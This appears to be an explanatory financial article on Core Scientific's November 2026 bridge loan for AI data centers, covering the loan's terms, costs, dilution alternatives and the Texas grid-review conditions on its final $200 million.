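# Core Scientific's $1.125 billion loan for AI data centers

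## The company and the loan

Core Scientific is an American company that used to mine bitcoin and now owns data centers and rents space in them to AI companies. On November 23, 2026, it signed a loan agreement for up to $1.125 billion and borrowed $925 million the same day, to keep building while it arranges longer-term debt. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and TD Securities arranged the loan, which runs for 364 days. Core Scientific disclosed it on November 30 in an 8-K, the form US-listed companies use to report important events to the securities regulator. The shares rose a little over 2% in trading before the market opened, according to CoinLab's *Core Scientific secures $1.125B loan for AI data centers* (2026).

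The contract is a "delayed-draw bridge credit agreement" (Basis Desk, *Core Scientific Signs Bridge Credit Facility via Wall Street*, 2026). A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower plans to repay from longer-term financing it does not yet have. Core Scientific plans to repay this one with project bonds, which a company repays from the rent of particular data centers and secures with those same data centers. Adam Sullivan, Core Scientific's chief executive, expects to complete the bond financing in early 2027.

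"Delayed draw" means the borrower may take the money in parts over time, if it meets stated conditions at each draw. Core Scientific took 82% of the money on the first day. It cannot draw the remaining $200 million until a Texas regulator confirms the status of the company's site in Pecos County and other conditions are met.

The loan has a floating interest rate, equal to SOFR (the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, a benchmark for short-term dollar borrowing) plus a margin that starts at 3.5 percentage points and rises the longer the loan stays unpaid. CoinLab gives the final repayment date as November 23, 2027, but 364 days from signing is November 22.

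### From bitcoin to AI

Bitcoin miners earn coins by running warehouses full of specialized computers around the clock, so they need large sites with a lot of electricity. AI companies want similar sites, which is why a failed miner could start a new business serving them.

Core Scientific joined the stock market by merging with a blank-check firm, a listed shell company that exists to buy a private business. Bloomberg Government's *Core Scientific Blank-Check Deal Backers Settle Court Challenge* (2025) values the deal at $4.3 billion and reports that the company became the largest listed bitcoin miner by computing power. In December 2022 it entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, and it emerged in January 2024. Shareholders sued the private equity firm behind the merger, arguing that insiders stood to make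 a windfall from the deal even if public investors lost everything. In November 2025 the backers agreed to pay $14.75 million to settle the case.

In June 2024, five months after leaving bankruptcy, Core Scientific signed contracts with CoreWeave, a cloud company that sells computing power for AI. Sidley (2024), the law firm that advised Core Scientific, valued the agreements at $3 billion. At the time, Core Scientific planned to expand into AI data centers while keeping its bitcoin mining capacity.

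The mining half of that plan did not last. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026* that, by November 2026, the company was due to finish its exit from mining in the fourth quarter and colocation had reached 92% of revenue. Colocation means renting out data center space, power and cooling to a tenant who installs its own computers. Three weeks later, Basis Desk and CoinLab still called Core Scientific a miner when they covered the loan.

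During this change, CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific, its landlord. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Agreement to Acquire Core Scientific* (2025) reports that CoreWeave offered 0.1235 of a new CoreWeave share for each Core Scientific share, a deal worth about $9 billion in total when the two companies announced it. The offer contained no cash, so its value per Core Scientific share changed by about 12 cents for every dollar change in CoreWeave's share price. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer on October 30, 2025, according to *Morgan Stanley Backs Up to $1bn Financing for Core Scientific*.

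If the shareholders had accepted CoreWeave's offer, CoreWeave, the tenant, would have owned the buildings and been responsible for paying for new ones. Because Core Scientific remained independent, it has to raise the money itself, less than three years after leaving bankruptcy.

### Spending first, rent later

Core Scientific needs so much money because a data center landlord starts collecting rent only after it has found a site and a power supply, built the data center, and handed the finished halls to the tenant.

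The first of these stages can cost hundreds of millions of dollars by itself. In August 2026 Core Scientific paid about $444.3 million in cash for a company called Polaris DS. The purchase mainly gave it access to electricity, through control of about 440 megawatts of grid-connected capacity in Muskogee, Oklahoma, according to Nordqvist (2026), *Core Scientific pays $444 million for 440MW Oklahoma power position*. The price was roughly $1 million per megawatt and did not include a finished AI data center. Earlier in the year the company had paid about $233 million for land and about 430 megawatts of power in Hunt County, Texas, according to its first-quarter results for 2026. Together the two purchases cost about $677 million, nearly three quarters of what the company drew in November.

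A power company that builds lines and substations for one enormous customer also wants security in case the customer leaves. The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Adds $600M Credit Facilities as AI Buildout Accelerates* reported that obligations to utilities had tied up roughly $300 million of Core Scientific's cash. The company expected to free that money with a credit package it signed in August 2026, which included $500 million for letters of credit. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not, and a utility can hold one in place of cash. Core Scientific's August 2026 press release put the fees at 1.75% a year plus a further 0.125%, so replacing $300 million of cash would cost about $5.6 million a year.

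During construction, contractors want payment as the work goes on, and makers of transformers and cooling equipment often want a deposit before they begin. A colocation tenant brings its own computers, which spares the landlord a very large expense, but it has no reason to pay for a hall before the hall is ready for them.

As an invented example, suppose a landlord spends $100 million on a site and $900 million on construction over two years, then collects $150 million a year after running costs for twelve years. Ignoring interest, the project brings in $1.8 billion for an outlay of $1 billion. But the landlord needs almost seven years of rent to recover that outlay, so it could not repay a 364-day loan out of the rent. Since a loan can come due years too early even when the project is sound, a bridge loan makes sense only if the borrower expects to replace it with longer-term financing.

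### Bridge, bond, rent

The intended sequence runs like this:

1. The banks lend for up to 364 days, and the company goes on buying equipment and building.
2. Core Scientific sells project bonds, in early 2027 if Sullivan's forecast holds, and uses the proceeds to pay off the banks.
3. The data centers open, tenants pay rent, and the rent pays the bondholders over a period of years.

The agreement gives the company little freedom to take these steps in another order. According to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), all money from new shares, new debt, asset sales and fees that tenants pay for ending their contracts must first go toward repaying the bridge loan. Core Scientific therefore can't sell bonds and spend the money on another site before repaying the banks.

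The company has been through the first two steps before. On March 4, 2026, it signed an earlier bridge loan, also with Morgan Stanley's lending arm. According to Core Scientific's March 2026 filing, that loan allowed up to ten separate advances, a fuller use of the delayed draw than the November loan has made so far. On April 21, the company began offering bonds. Core Scientific's April 2026 filing said a subsidiary would issue the bonds and pay the proceeds to the parent company, which would then repay the bridge loan. The sale closed on May 6 and raised $3.3 billion at an interest rate of 7.75%, with repayment due in 2031.

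The bond sale closed nine weeks after the company signed that bridge loan. This is decent evidence that the company and its banks know how to follow a bridge loan with a bond sale, but weaker evidence that bond investors will be as willing the second time. Sullivan described the market as selective when he announced the November loan, according to CFi.CN's *Core Scientific 11亿桥贷支持AI扩张* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

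### Who owes the money

In March the borrower was the publicly traded parent company, Core Scientific, Inc. The November borrowers are two of its subsidiaries, Core Scientific Finance II LLC and Core Scientific Finance III LLC, which owe the money jointly. Two holding companies with similar names sit between them and the parent. These details come from Basis Desk, whose software drafts its articles from regulatory filings. Morgan Stanley's lending arm, Morgan Stanley Senior Funding, represents all the lenders. It handles the payments as administrative agent and, as collateral agent, looks after the lenders' claims on whatever the borrowers have pledged.

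Core Scientific, Inc. guarantees the loan, so the lenders can demand the money from it if the two subsidiaries that borrowed cannot pay. Companies often borrow through subsidiaries to protect the rest of the business from a bad project, but the guarantee removes that protection. Cape Fear Advisors describes a different arrangement in a loan that CoreWeave arranged in March 2026 to pay for equipment serving Meta. Apart from some customary exceptions, those lenders have no claim on CoreWeave itself and can recover their money only from the equipment and Meta's contract. Because Core Scientific has no such limit on its liability, a shareholder should count the $925 million as the company's own debt, even though its subsidiaries are the borrowers.

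Core Scientific most likely borrowed through subsidiaries because of collateral. In August, when it arranged the credit package that included the letters of credit, it gave those lenders a first-priority lien on substantially all the assets of the parent and of the subsidiaries that guaranteed the package. A first-priority lien is a claim on pledged assets that comes ahead of other claims on them. Two sets of lenders can't both have first claim on the same building unless they agree to share it. By borrowing through separate companies, Core Scientific can offer the November lenders a claim on different assets, such as those the companies already own or buy with the loan.

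This is an inference from how the company has arranged its subsidiaries. CoinLab calls the loan secured, but neither it nor Basis Desk lists the collateral. If the inference is right, the parent's guarantee is worth somewhat less than it first appears, because the November lenders would be repaid from the parent's other assets only after the August lenders, whose facilities total $600 million. The two groups are unlikely to fight about this, since they are largely the same banks. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, TD Securities and JPMorgan Chase were each due to provide a quarter of the August package, or $150 million, and all but JPMorgan also arranged the November loan.

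The borrowers may spend the money on general corporate purposes connected with developing data centers. CoinLab lists equipment, energy deposits, real estate and pre-development costs (ordinarily design, permits and engineering studies). These bills all come due before any tenant pays rent, so the permitted uses fit the company's stated purpose for the loan. They are also broad enough that the company can move money from one site to another as its plans change, and an investor can't tell from the list which data centers the company will finish with the $925 million.

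No more than half of the loan may go to projects in Pecos County, Texas, where the company plans to add 1.5 gigawatts of capacity. Half would be $562.5 million if Core Scientific drew the entire loan, and is $462.5 million of what it has drawn so far. The Pecos site has also delayed the last $200 million, so the lenders presumably wanted to limit how much of their money depended on it. The cap restricts total spending in Pecos less than it appears to, because each dollar of the loan spent in Oklahoma frees a dollar of the company's other cash for Pecos.

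## The cost of the loan compared with selling shares

Core Scientific pays interest for every day it owes the money, plus fees. The margin over SOFR rises three times over the life of the loan. The table shows each step and the interest on $925 million, assuming SOFR stays at 4.2%.

| Period | Days | Margin over SOFR | Total rate | Interest in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 23, 2026 to February 20, 2027 | 90 | 3.50 points | 7.70% | $17.8 million |
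| February 21 to May 21 | 90 | 3.75 points | 7.95% | $18.4 million |
| May 22 to August 19 | 90 | 4.25 points | 8.45% | $19.5 million |
| August 20 to November 22 | 94 | 4.75 points | 8.95% | $21.6 million |

These figures use a 360-day year, as is customary for loans tied to SOFR. The starting margin is one percentage point higher than on the March bridge loan and twice the 1.75 points on the August credit line, according to *Core Scientific Secures $600 Million Senior Secured Credit Facilities* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, Cooley.

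### Interest and fees

SOFR changes daily, so nobody can know the exact cost of the loan in advance. The 4.2% is an estimate, and it comes from the loan's interest reserve. This is cash that Core Scientific has to set aside so that the lenders get their interest even if the company runs short. The reserve is $12,069,667.99, enough for two months. The first two months of the loan have 61 days, and interest of that size over 61 days works out at 7.7% a year on $925 million. Taking away the margin of 3.5 points leaves 4.2%. (With two months of 30 days each, the total rate would be 7.8% and SOFR 4.3%.)

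The estimate may be a little high. Core Scientific's *Form 10-Q* for the first quarter of 2026 gives a rate of 6.2% on the March bridge loan, which had a margin of 2.5 points, so the benchmark then was about 3.7%. Either short-term rates rose by half a point between March and November, or the lenders made the reserve a bit larger than two months of interest. If SOFR is 3.7%, the cost is $1.6 million lower than estimated here for a loan that ends on March 31, 2027, and $4.7 million lower for one that lasts all 364 days.

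The reserve reduces what Core Scientific can spend on building, but it isn't an extra cost, since the money belongs to the company until it goes to pay interest. The commitment and underwriting fees also reduce the building money. They pay the banks for promising the loan and for taking the risk of finding other lenders, and they come to at most $15.19 million, or 1.35% of the full $1.125 billion. If Core Scientific takes both the fees and the reserve out of the $925 million, it has about $898 million left for data centers.

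Adding the maximum fees to the interest gives the cost of the loan under two assumptions about when the company repays it.

| | Repaid on March 31, 2027 | Held for all 364 days |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | $25.6 million | $77.3 million |
| Commitment and underwriting fees, at most | $15.2 million | $15.2 million |
| Total | $40.8 million | $92.5 million |
| Total as a yearly rate | 12.6% | 10.0% |

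The margin accounts for $11.8 million of the interest in the first case and $38.1 million in the second. The rest comes from SOFR, which any borrower with a floating rate would pay.

The yearly rate is higher for the shorter loan because the same fees cover 128 days of borrowing instead of 364. Keeping the loan longer still costs more in total, because the company can't recover fees it has already paid, and another month of borrowing in April or May costs about $6 million.

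The totals leave out the delayed syndication fees, which Core Scientific owes if the loan is still outstanding at certain dates. Each quarter of a percent that the lenders charge on $925 million would cost the company another $2.3 million.

### Why the price rises

Banks that arrange a bridge loan don't usually want to hold it for long. They earn fees for arranging the money, and they expect to be repaid from a bond sale or to syndicate the loan, which means passing parts of it to other lenders. If a bank has promised a few hundred million dollars and can't find anyone to share the loan, it has a large sum tied up with one company. A delayed syndication fee compensates the bank for that.

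The rising margin compensates the banks for a related risk. If Core Scientific still owes the money in September 2027, something has probably gone wrong, such as bond investors turning the company down or construction running late. The loan would then be riskier than when the banks made it in November 2026. The banks can't know at signing whether this will happen, so they agree on the higher margin in advance. With a flat margin, the company could also delay its bond sale for months in the hope of better terms, while the banks carried the risk without earning a higher margin.

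These increases put little pressure on the company to repay, far less than the November 2027 deadline does. The first adds about $6,400 a day, which is small for a company with $925 million to refinance. All three together add about $32,000 a day. The total rate would be about 9% at its highest, whereas investors who bought the company's April bonds in late November could expect a yield of nearly 10%, according to CFi.CN. If new bonds had to pay that much, Core Scientific would save interest by keeping the bridge loan until it came due.

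Depending on their size, the syndication fees may give the company a stronger reason to repay early. On the March loan, they began 106 days after signing, according to Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2026). The company repaid that loan after 63 days, before the first fee came due. If the November loan follows the same timetable, the first fee would be due on March 9, 2027, so Core Scientific would owe it even if it repaid the loan at the end of March.

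### What a share sale would have taken

The usual argument for borrowing is that a loan creates no new shares, so the existing owners keep the whole company. Core Scientific's shares closed at $11.36 on November 27, the last trading day before it announced the loan. At that price, the company would have had to sell about 81.4 million new shares to raise $925 million, adding 25% to the about 322 million already outstanding.

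An existing owner's stake would have shrunk by less than that. The sale would have brought the total to about 403 million shares, so someone who held 1% of the company before it would have held about 0.8% afterward, a fall of one fifth.

In practice, Core Scientific would probably have had to sell even more shares. Buyers of a large block usually want a discount, and the banks that sell it take a fee. With a hypothetical 5% discount and 3% fee, the company would have received about $10.47 per share and needed to sell 88 million shares.

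The cost of selling shares also depends on timing. Google Finance listed a closing price of $15.36 on October 8 and a high of $30.46 over the previous year. The company could have raised the same $925 million by selling about 60 million shares at the October price, or about 30 million at the high. By late November the price was below $13.36, the low for the year to October.

The existing owners' stake would have shrunk by a fifth, but it would have kept its value if the new shares had sold at the market price, because the company would have received $925 million in cash. The company was worth about $3.66 billion on the stock market, and the cash would have raised that to $4.58 billion. Divided by 403 million shares, that is still $11.36 a share.

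Existing owners lose when the company sells shares for less than they are worth. If a share were worth $15, selling 81.4 million shares at $11.36 would transfer about $237 million of value from existing owners to the buyers, or 73 cents per existing share. If a share were worth $9, existing owners would gain at the buyers' expense, and the company would do well to sell as many shares as it could. Whether dilution is expensive therefore depends on whether the market price is right. Managers nearly always believe their shares are undervalued, so their reluctance to sell isn't strong evidence that the shares are.

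### Comparing the cost to existing owners

Spread over 322 million shares, the loan costs about 13 cents a share if Core Scientific repays it on March 31, 2027, and 29 cents if it takes the full term, both well below the 73 cents in the example above. But this comparison makes selling shares look worse than it is, because the company never has to pay back the money from new shares, while it must repay the loan in less than a year.

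A fairer comparison includes the cost of the bonds that are supposed to replace the loan. In May 2026 Core Scientific estimated that it would keep $3.24 billion of its $3.3 billion bond sale, so selling the bonds would cost nearly 2% of the total. At that rate, selling $925 million of bonds would cost about $17 million. The company would also owe interest on the $925 million, about $72 million a year at the 7.75% it agreed to pay in April or about $93 million at 10%.

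New shareholders would receive no interest, but they would own about 20.2% of whatever the company earned for its shareholders. At an interest rate of 10%, the interest on the $925 million would be about $93 million a year. Selling shares would cost existing owners roughly the same if those earnings, before that interest, were about $458 million a year, since 20.2% of $458 million is about $93 million. Existing owners do better with debt if the company earns more than that, because the bondholders' interest stays the same while the new shareholders' part of the profit would grow, and worse if it earns less.

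The company was far from $458 million in early 2026. It lost $347 million in the first quarter, including a $266 million write-down on its mining business. One bad quarter while a company is changing its business is weak evidence of its profits in 2029, but a shareholder who prefers the loan is relying on data centers that have yet to prove profitable.

### Who bears the loss if the projects fail

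The loan and a share sale also divide gains and losses differently. Suppose the rest of Core Scientific is worth its stock market value of $3.66 billion, and the company puts the whole $925 million into new projects. The table shows what one existing share would be worth, depending on how the projects turn out. It leaves out interest and fees, which would lower each value in the loan column by 13 cents if the company repaid at the end of March.

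| What the new projects turn out to be worth | Value of a share after borrowing | Value of a share after a share sale |
|---|---|---|
| $1.85 billion (twice their cost) | $14.23 | $13.65 |
| $925 million (their cost) | $11.36 | $11.36 |
| $462.5 million (half their cost) | $9.92 | $10.21 |
| Nothing | $8.49 | $9.07 |

With a loan, the existing owners take all of any gain or loss, since the lenders are owed the same sum either way. After a share sale, the new owners would take about 20% of any gain or loss. The lenders lose money only if the borrowers, the collateral and the parent company together can't cover the debt, and in this example they easily could.

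For a shareholder, whether the data centers make money matters much more than how the company pays for them. The difference between the columns never exceeds 58 cents a share, while the success or failure of the projects moves the share price by more than $5.

The example has one large gap because it ignores when the loan is due. It treats a loss only as a lower share price. A real borrower can own valuable projects and still fail to repay a loan when it falls due, and then the lenders can go after the collateral. Shareholders can't demand their money back from the company. Core Scientific has already been through one bankruptcy, so this difference between debt and shares deserves more weight than the cents in the table.

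### The case for borrowing

One argument for the loan is that Core Scientific's share price had fallen from $15.36 to $11.36 in seven weeks. Selling 81 million shares at the lower price would have locked in that fall. By borrowing, the company can sell shares later, possibly at a better price, or never sell them at all.

The loan was also quick, giving Core Scientific the $925 million on the day it signed. An average of about 11.4 million of its shares traded each day in early October, according to Google Finance, so the 81 million new shares would have equaled about seven full days of trading. A company can sell shares gradually to avoid pushing down the price, but if Core Scientific had limited its sales to a tenth of each day's trading, it would have needed about 72 trading days, or more than three months.

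At the end of March 2026, Core Scientific expected to spend about $1.47 billion under contracts it had already signed, nearly all of it within a year. A tenant was to cover $434 million of that, leaving the company to pay more than $1 billion. It can generally cancel equipment orders before delivery, but if it ends a construction contract, it has to pay for all work finished or in progress, plus any fees. Stopping a half-built data center to wait for a better share price would therefore be expensive and would delay rental income.

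The tax savings that usually favor debt over selling shares are worth little to Core Scientific for now. Companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profits, so lower taxes offset part of the cost of borrowing. But Core Scientific recorded only $0.6 million of income tax in the first quarter of 2026, all of it state tax, and it doubted that it would earn enough to use the deductions it already had. More deductions might help in later years if it earns enough to use them.

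### The case for selling shares

The argument for selling shares instead is that Core Scientific already owes a lot. It has $3.3 billion of bonds from the April sale and had $1.085 billion of convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares) at the end of March. The new loan brings the total to about $5.3 billion, against a stock market value of $3.66 billion. If the company had raised the $925 million from shareholders, its debt would have stayed at about $4.4 billion and its market value would have risen to about $4.6 billion. Lenders can expect to lose less if a company with more equity gets into trouble, so they may accept a lower interest rate on its next bonds.

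Core Scientific owes about $340 million a year in interest on the April bonds (about $256 million), the older of its two convertible notes (about $14 million) and the new loan (initially about $71 million). Its colocation business made a gross profit of $43.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, or about $176 million a year at that rate. The gap should narrow as more halls open and rent grows, and some of the money from the April bonds went into a reserve to cover their payments. But each new loan makes the company depend more on those halls opening on time.

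If a transformer arrives six months late, a company loses six months of rent however it financed the project. If it used a 364-day loan, it may also have to refinance during the delay, when lenders and bond buyers know that it has no choice. Selling shares avoids that risk because shares have no repayment date.

The loan looks like the better choice for existing owners if Core Scientific can sell bonds by the spring at a rate close to the November yield on its April bonds. The loan is cheap compared with a badly timed share sale. A long delay or a much higher bond rate could make it a poor choice, because the company would have paid for the loan and might still have to sell shares to repay it.

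### A share sale postponed

The loan gives Core Scientific time, but the company still has to find the money to repay it. If bond investors offer less than the company needs, selling shares is an obvious way to raise the rest, and the loan agreement already requires the cash from any share sale to go to the lenders.

If the bond sale fails completely and the company sells shares on March 31, 2027, it would need $966 million to cover both the $925 million and the $40.8 million that the loan will have cost by then. At $11.86 a share, it would have to sell 81.4 million shares, the same number as in November. The share price therefore has to rise by a little over 4% in four months for the company to break even on waiting. After the full 364 days, it would have to rise by 10%, to about $12.50.

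If the price rises further than that, existing owners gain from the delay. If it falls to $8, the company has to sell about 121 million shares, and the total number of shares grows by 37% instead of 25%. The price is also more likely to fall in the case where the company needs to sell shares, because news of a failed bond sale would probably discourage buyers. The delay is therefore riskier for existing owners than an even chance of a higher or lower price would be.

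These numbers are for an extreme case. The company might instead sell bonds for most of the sum and shares for the rest. Selling $200 million of shares at $11.36 each would create fewer than 18 million new shares.

### Warrants and convertible notes

The number of shares is likely to grow whatever happens with the bonds, because other investors hold warrants and convertible notes that give them the right to new shares. A warrant lets its holder buy a new share at a fixed price. A convertible note is a loan to the company that the holder can exchange for shares, also at a fixed price, instead of being repaid. The table uses the amounts outstanding on March 31, 2026, from Core Scientific's quarterly report.

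| Security | Price per new share | Shares it could create | Last date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tranche 1 warrants | $6.81 | 96.7 million | January 23, 2027 |
| Tranche 2 warrants | $0.01 | 7.8 million | January 23, 2029 |
| Convertible notes of $460 million | About $11.00 | 41.8 million | September 1, 2029 |
| Convertible notes of $625 million | About $22.49 | 27.8 million | June 15, 2031 |

The warrants and notes could together add about 174 million shares, more than twice as many as the share sale that the loan replaced. A "fully diluted" share count includes potential shares like these as well as those already issued. Core Scientific's fully diluted count is about 496 million, excluding employee stock awards. Selling 81.4 million new shares would increase that count by 16%, whereas it would increase the number of shares already issued by 25%. Which percentage is fairer depends on how many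 of the warrants and notes one expects to become shares.

Holders will almost certainly exercise the remaining Tranche 2 warrants, since each costs only a penny to exercise. Core Scientific issued 81.9 million Tranche 2 warrants in January 2024, the month it left bankruptcy, and later announced that its share price had been high enough to meet the condition for exercising them. Holders had exercised all but 7.8 million by the end of March 2026.

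The Tranche 1 warrants matter more for this loan because they expire on January 23, 2027, two months after the company signed it. At a share price of $11.36, each warrant lets its holder buy a share for $6.81, a discount of $4.55. The share price would have to fall by 40% before the warrants became worthless, so most holders have good reason to exercise them before they expire. The company's share count rose by only about 5 million between the end of March and late November, which suggests that nearly all of these warrants were still unexercised.

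If every warrant holder exercises and pays in cash, Core Scientific will issue 96.7 million shares, 30% of its current total, and receive about $659 million. That would repay 71% of the $925 million, but loan agreements often make exceptions to their repayment rules, so the company might be able to spend some of it on construction instead. Either way, it would depend much less on the bond sale. The company might not receive the cash, because the share price could drop before the deadline. If the terms let holders give up some of their warrants instead of paying, it would also issue fewer shares and receive no cash for them.

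When Core Scientific calculates earnings per share, it measures this dilution with the treasury stock method, which assumes that a company spends the cash from warrants on buying back its own shares at the market price. At $11.36 a share, $659 million would buy back about 58 million shares, leaving a net increase of about 39 million, or 12%. This is a better measure of what existing owners give up because it counts the cash they get in return. Investors have known about the warrants since 2024, so the $11.36 price presumably reflects them already. New shares sold to repay the loan would add to the dilution.

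The convertible notes are less likely to turn into shares soon. The $460 million of notes have a conversion price of about $11.00, just under the market price in late November, but holders can convert them only in certain circumstances, such as when the share price has been above about $14.30 on at least 20 of the last 30 trading days of the previous quarter. The share price met that condition in late 2025 and again in early 2026, yet nobody converted in the first quarter of 2026. The price would have to rise 26% from $11.36 to reach about $14.30. For the $625 million of notes, conversion makes sense only if the share price roughly doubles.

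A low share price therefore protects existing owners from this part of the dilution but leaves the company with the debt. If holders don't convert, the company will have to repay them in cash, with $460 million due in September 2029 and $625 million in June 2031. The $3.3 billion of bonds sold in April also fall due in 2031.

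## Conditions for borrowing the remaining $200 million

Core Scientific can't borrow the last $200 million until the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, confirms that the company's Pecos County site is eligible for a grid review known as Batch Zero and counts as "base load" in that review. The company must then certify this to Morgan Stanley Senior Funding, the lenders' agent, to lift the "availability block" on the money.

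Even after the block is lifted, the company needs a stock market value of at least $3 billion at the close of the day before it borrows, and at least $150 million of liquidity, which is roughly the cash it can use straight away.

The block protects the lenders from paying for a data center that has no electricity. A finished hall earns nothing if the grid operator won't let it draw power, and lenders who took it over after a default would struggle to sell it for what it cost.

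### How Batch Zero works

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid. By June 2026, large power users had asked to connect 438 gigawatts of new demand to it, almost 90% of it for data centers, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026). Demand on the whole grid peaked at about 85 gigawatts in the summer of 2023. ERCOT considered its demand forecasts wrong because of the flood of data center requests, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). Taken literally, the forecasts meant that Texas had to more than quadruple its energy production within six years.

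Many of these projects will probably never be built. A developer can request power at several sites and build at only one, which is presumably why ERCOT now requires applicants to disclose any similar requests they have made elsewhere.

Studying projects one at a time also caused problems. Suppose a power line has 400 megawatts to spare and two developers each want 300. The line can carry either project but not both, so once ERCOT approves one, engineers have to redo their study of the other. With hundreds of projects in the queue, studies can go out of date faster than engineers can finish them.

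Batch Zero is a one-time study of how "large loads", meaning users that want 75 megawatts or more, would together affect the grid's reliability. *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (Webb, 2026) reports that the commission voted for the rules on June 18, 2026. ERCOT sorts every large load into one of three classes, and the table shows where it has provisionally put Core Scientific's Texas sites.

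| Class | What it means for the site | Core Scientific's sites |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | ERCOT accepts the site's demand without further study | Pecos (existing 300 megawatts), Denton (existing 297), Hunt County (planned 431) |
| Studied load | The study decides how much power the site gets, and when | Pecos (additional 300 megawatts) |
| Not eligible | The site can't switch on and has to wait for a later study | None |

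In Batch Zero, "base load" means demand that ERCOT takes as given when it calculates how much more the grid can carry, not constant demand, as the term usually means in the power industry. A site could qualify by already running on July 10, 2026, or by having gone far enough through the earlier studies by then, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *ERCOT Approves Implementing New “Batch Zero Process” for Large Load Interconnections* (2026).

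The difference between the first two classes matters a lot to a lender. A base load site has its power or a settled claim to it, while a studied site might get all the power requested, only part of it, or all of it several years late.

### The governor's audit

ERCOT was supposed to classify every large load by August 7, 2026. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to audit every data center project in the queue before letting any proceed. He warned that developers who didn't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on local communities could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

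ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day. It also stopped giving large data centers and crypto mines approval to switch on, which held up 17 projects that had finished every other step. Together, those projects were expected to use 6,608 megawatts within five years.

The pause on classification was only partial. ERCOT sent out provisional results on September 3, with conditions attached, as it announced in ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). The final results have to wait for the audit. In a presentation to the commission on August 20, ERCOT (2026) gave this timetable:

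1. In August and September, ERCOT asks utilities for information about each large project that hasn't switched on yet.
2. In October and November, it follows up, and developers get a chance to explain or fix anything that doesn't add up.
3. On December 10, it files a report on which projects passed. It will disqualify any that failed or didn't respond.
4. On December 17, the commission holds a public meeting.

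As of December 5, the last two steps are still to come, so the block remains in place.

Depending on how a project qualified, ERCOT may check for a deed or lease for the land, purchase orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, a building contract, or proof that a customer will use the power. It may also inspect sites whose owners want to switch them on before April 2027.

Developers often fail paperwork like this at first. By August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the technical models that show how a site would behave on the grid, and found only about 18% acceptable on the first attempt. A developer has 24 days to correct a bad model before ERCOT removes the project from Batch Zero, so a first failure is usually fixable.

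Some evidence suggests that the commission isn't looking for reasons to turn data centers away. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in September the commission adopted separate connection rules that were milder than its March proposal, with no nonrefundable fee and longer deadlines for switching on. But this is weak evidence about any one site, and the governor's order came from outside the commission.

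### What the block requires of Pecos

On September 10, Core Scientific reported that the Pecos site was in two classes at once. Its existing 300 megawatts had conditional approval as base load, because the site began drawing power after March 25, 2022 and before July 10, 2026. A further 300 megawatts had conditional approval only as studied load. (That is only a fifth of the planned 1.5-gigawatt expansion, so the rest would need power from somewhere else, such as a later ERCOT study or generators on the site.)

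Whether the block is a formality or a serious obstacle depends on which of these the lenders mean by "the site".

If the conditions refer to the existing 300 megawatts, Core Scientific should meet them easily. Those megawatts already qualify, so their eligibility doesn't depend on a contractor finishing on time. They are also outside ERCOT's audit, which covers only projects that have not yet switched on.

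If the lenders mean all 600 megawatts, the company can't meet the condition unless ERCOT reclassifies the second half. This reading seems unlikely. Core Scientific published the two classifications more than two months before it signed the loan, so the banks knew about them. It would also have been strange for the company to pay fees on $200 million that it had no way of borrowing.

Even on the easier reading, the block might not lift on December 17. ERCOT classifies the sites, but the loan requires confirmation from the commission, which oversees ERCOT. The commission could accept ERCOT's report without naming Pecos, especially if the report covers only projects that aren't running yet. Core Scientific and the lenders' agent would then have to agree on what counts as confirmation. Lenders who want the project to succeed would probably be flexible, but the company can't count on it.

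The timing matters because the loan is short. If Core Scientific drew the $200 million on December 17 and repaid it on March 31, it would have the money for 104 days and pay about $4.5 million in interest, assuming SOFR is 4.2%. If the lenders wanted to see the study's results first, the company would have to wait for them until April 9, 2027, when they are due. By then it hopes to have sold its bonds and repaid the loan. In that case it would have no use for the $200 million, but might have paid as much as $2.7 million in fees for it (1.35% of the amount).

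The April date could also slip. ERCOT told the commission in August that it didn't yet know how the audit would affect the study and might ask for more time. *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a memo to clients from the law firm Gibson Dunn, says the audit has not yet affected the date.

### The $3 billion market value test

Once the block lifts, Core Scientific has to pass the market value test each time it borrows, as it had to for the first $925 million. That earlier test used the closing price from Friday, November 20, because the company signed on a Monday.

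The test uses a fully diluted share count. If it counted only the 322,236,200 shares the company had outstanding, the company would fail whenever its shares closed below $9.31, the price at which those shares are worth $3 billion. Including potential shares from warrants and convertible notes raises the company's measured value at any given price, so the share price can fall further before the company fails. The size of this difference depends on the method used to count the potential shares.

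| How the shares are counted | Lowest price that passes | Fall from $11.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued shares only | $9.31 | 18% |
| Treasury stock method | $8.57 | 25% |
| Every share that warrants and notes could create | $6.05 | 47% |

The treasury stock method counts only part of the warrants, while the last row counts every possible share. At $6.05 a share, nobody would pay $6.81 to exercise a Tranche 1 warrant or convert notes at $11.00, yet the company would pass only if those shares were counted. A careful lender would therefore prefer the treasury stock method, while a borrower would want every possible share included.

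Core Scientific's shares came close to the strictest of these prices on November 25, two days after the company signed the loan, when they fell as low as $9.96. At that price, the issued shares were worth about $3.21 billion, and a further fall of 65 cents would have taken them below the minimum. The shares closed at $11.36 on November 27, 14% above the low. The premarket gain that CoinLab reported on November 30 would put them at about $11.62.

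A gap of 18% or 25% is not very wide for a share whose price fell 26% between October 8 and November 27. Another fall of that size would take the price to $8.40, and the company would fail by either of the first two methods.

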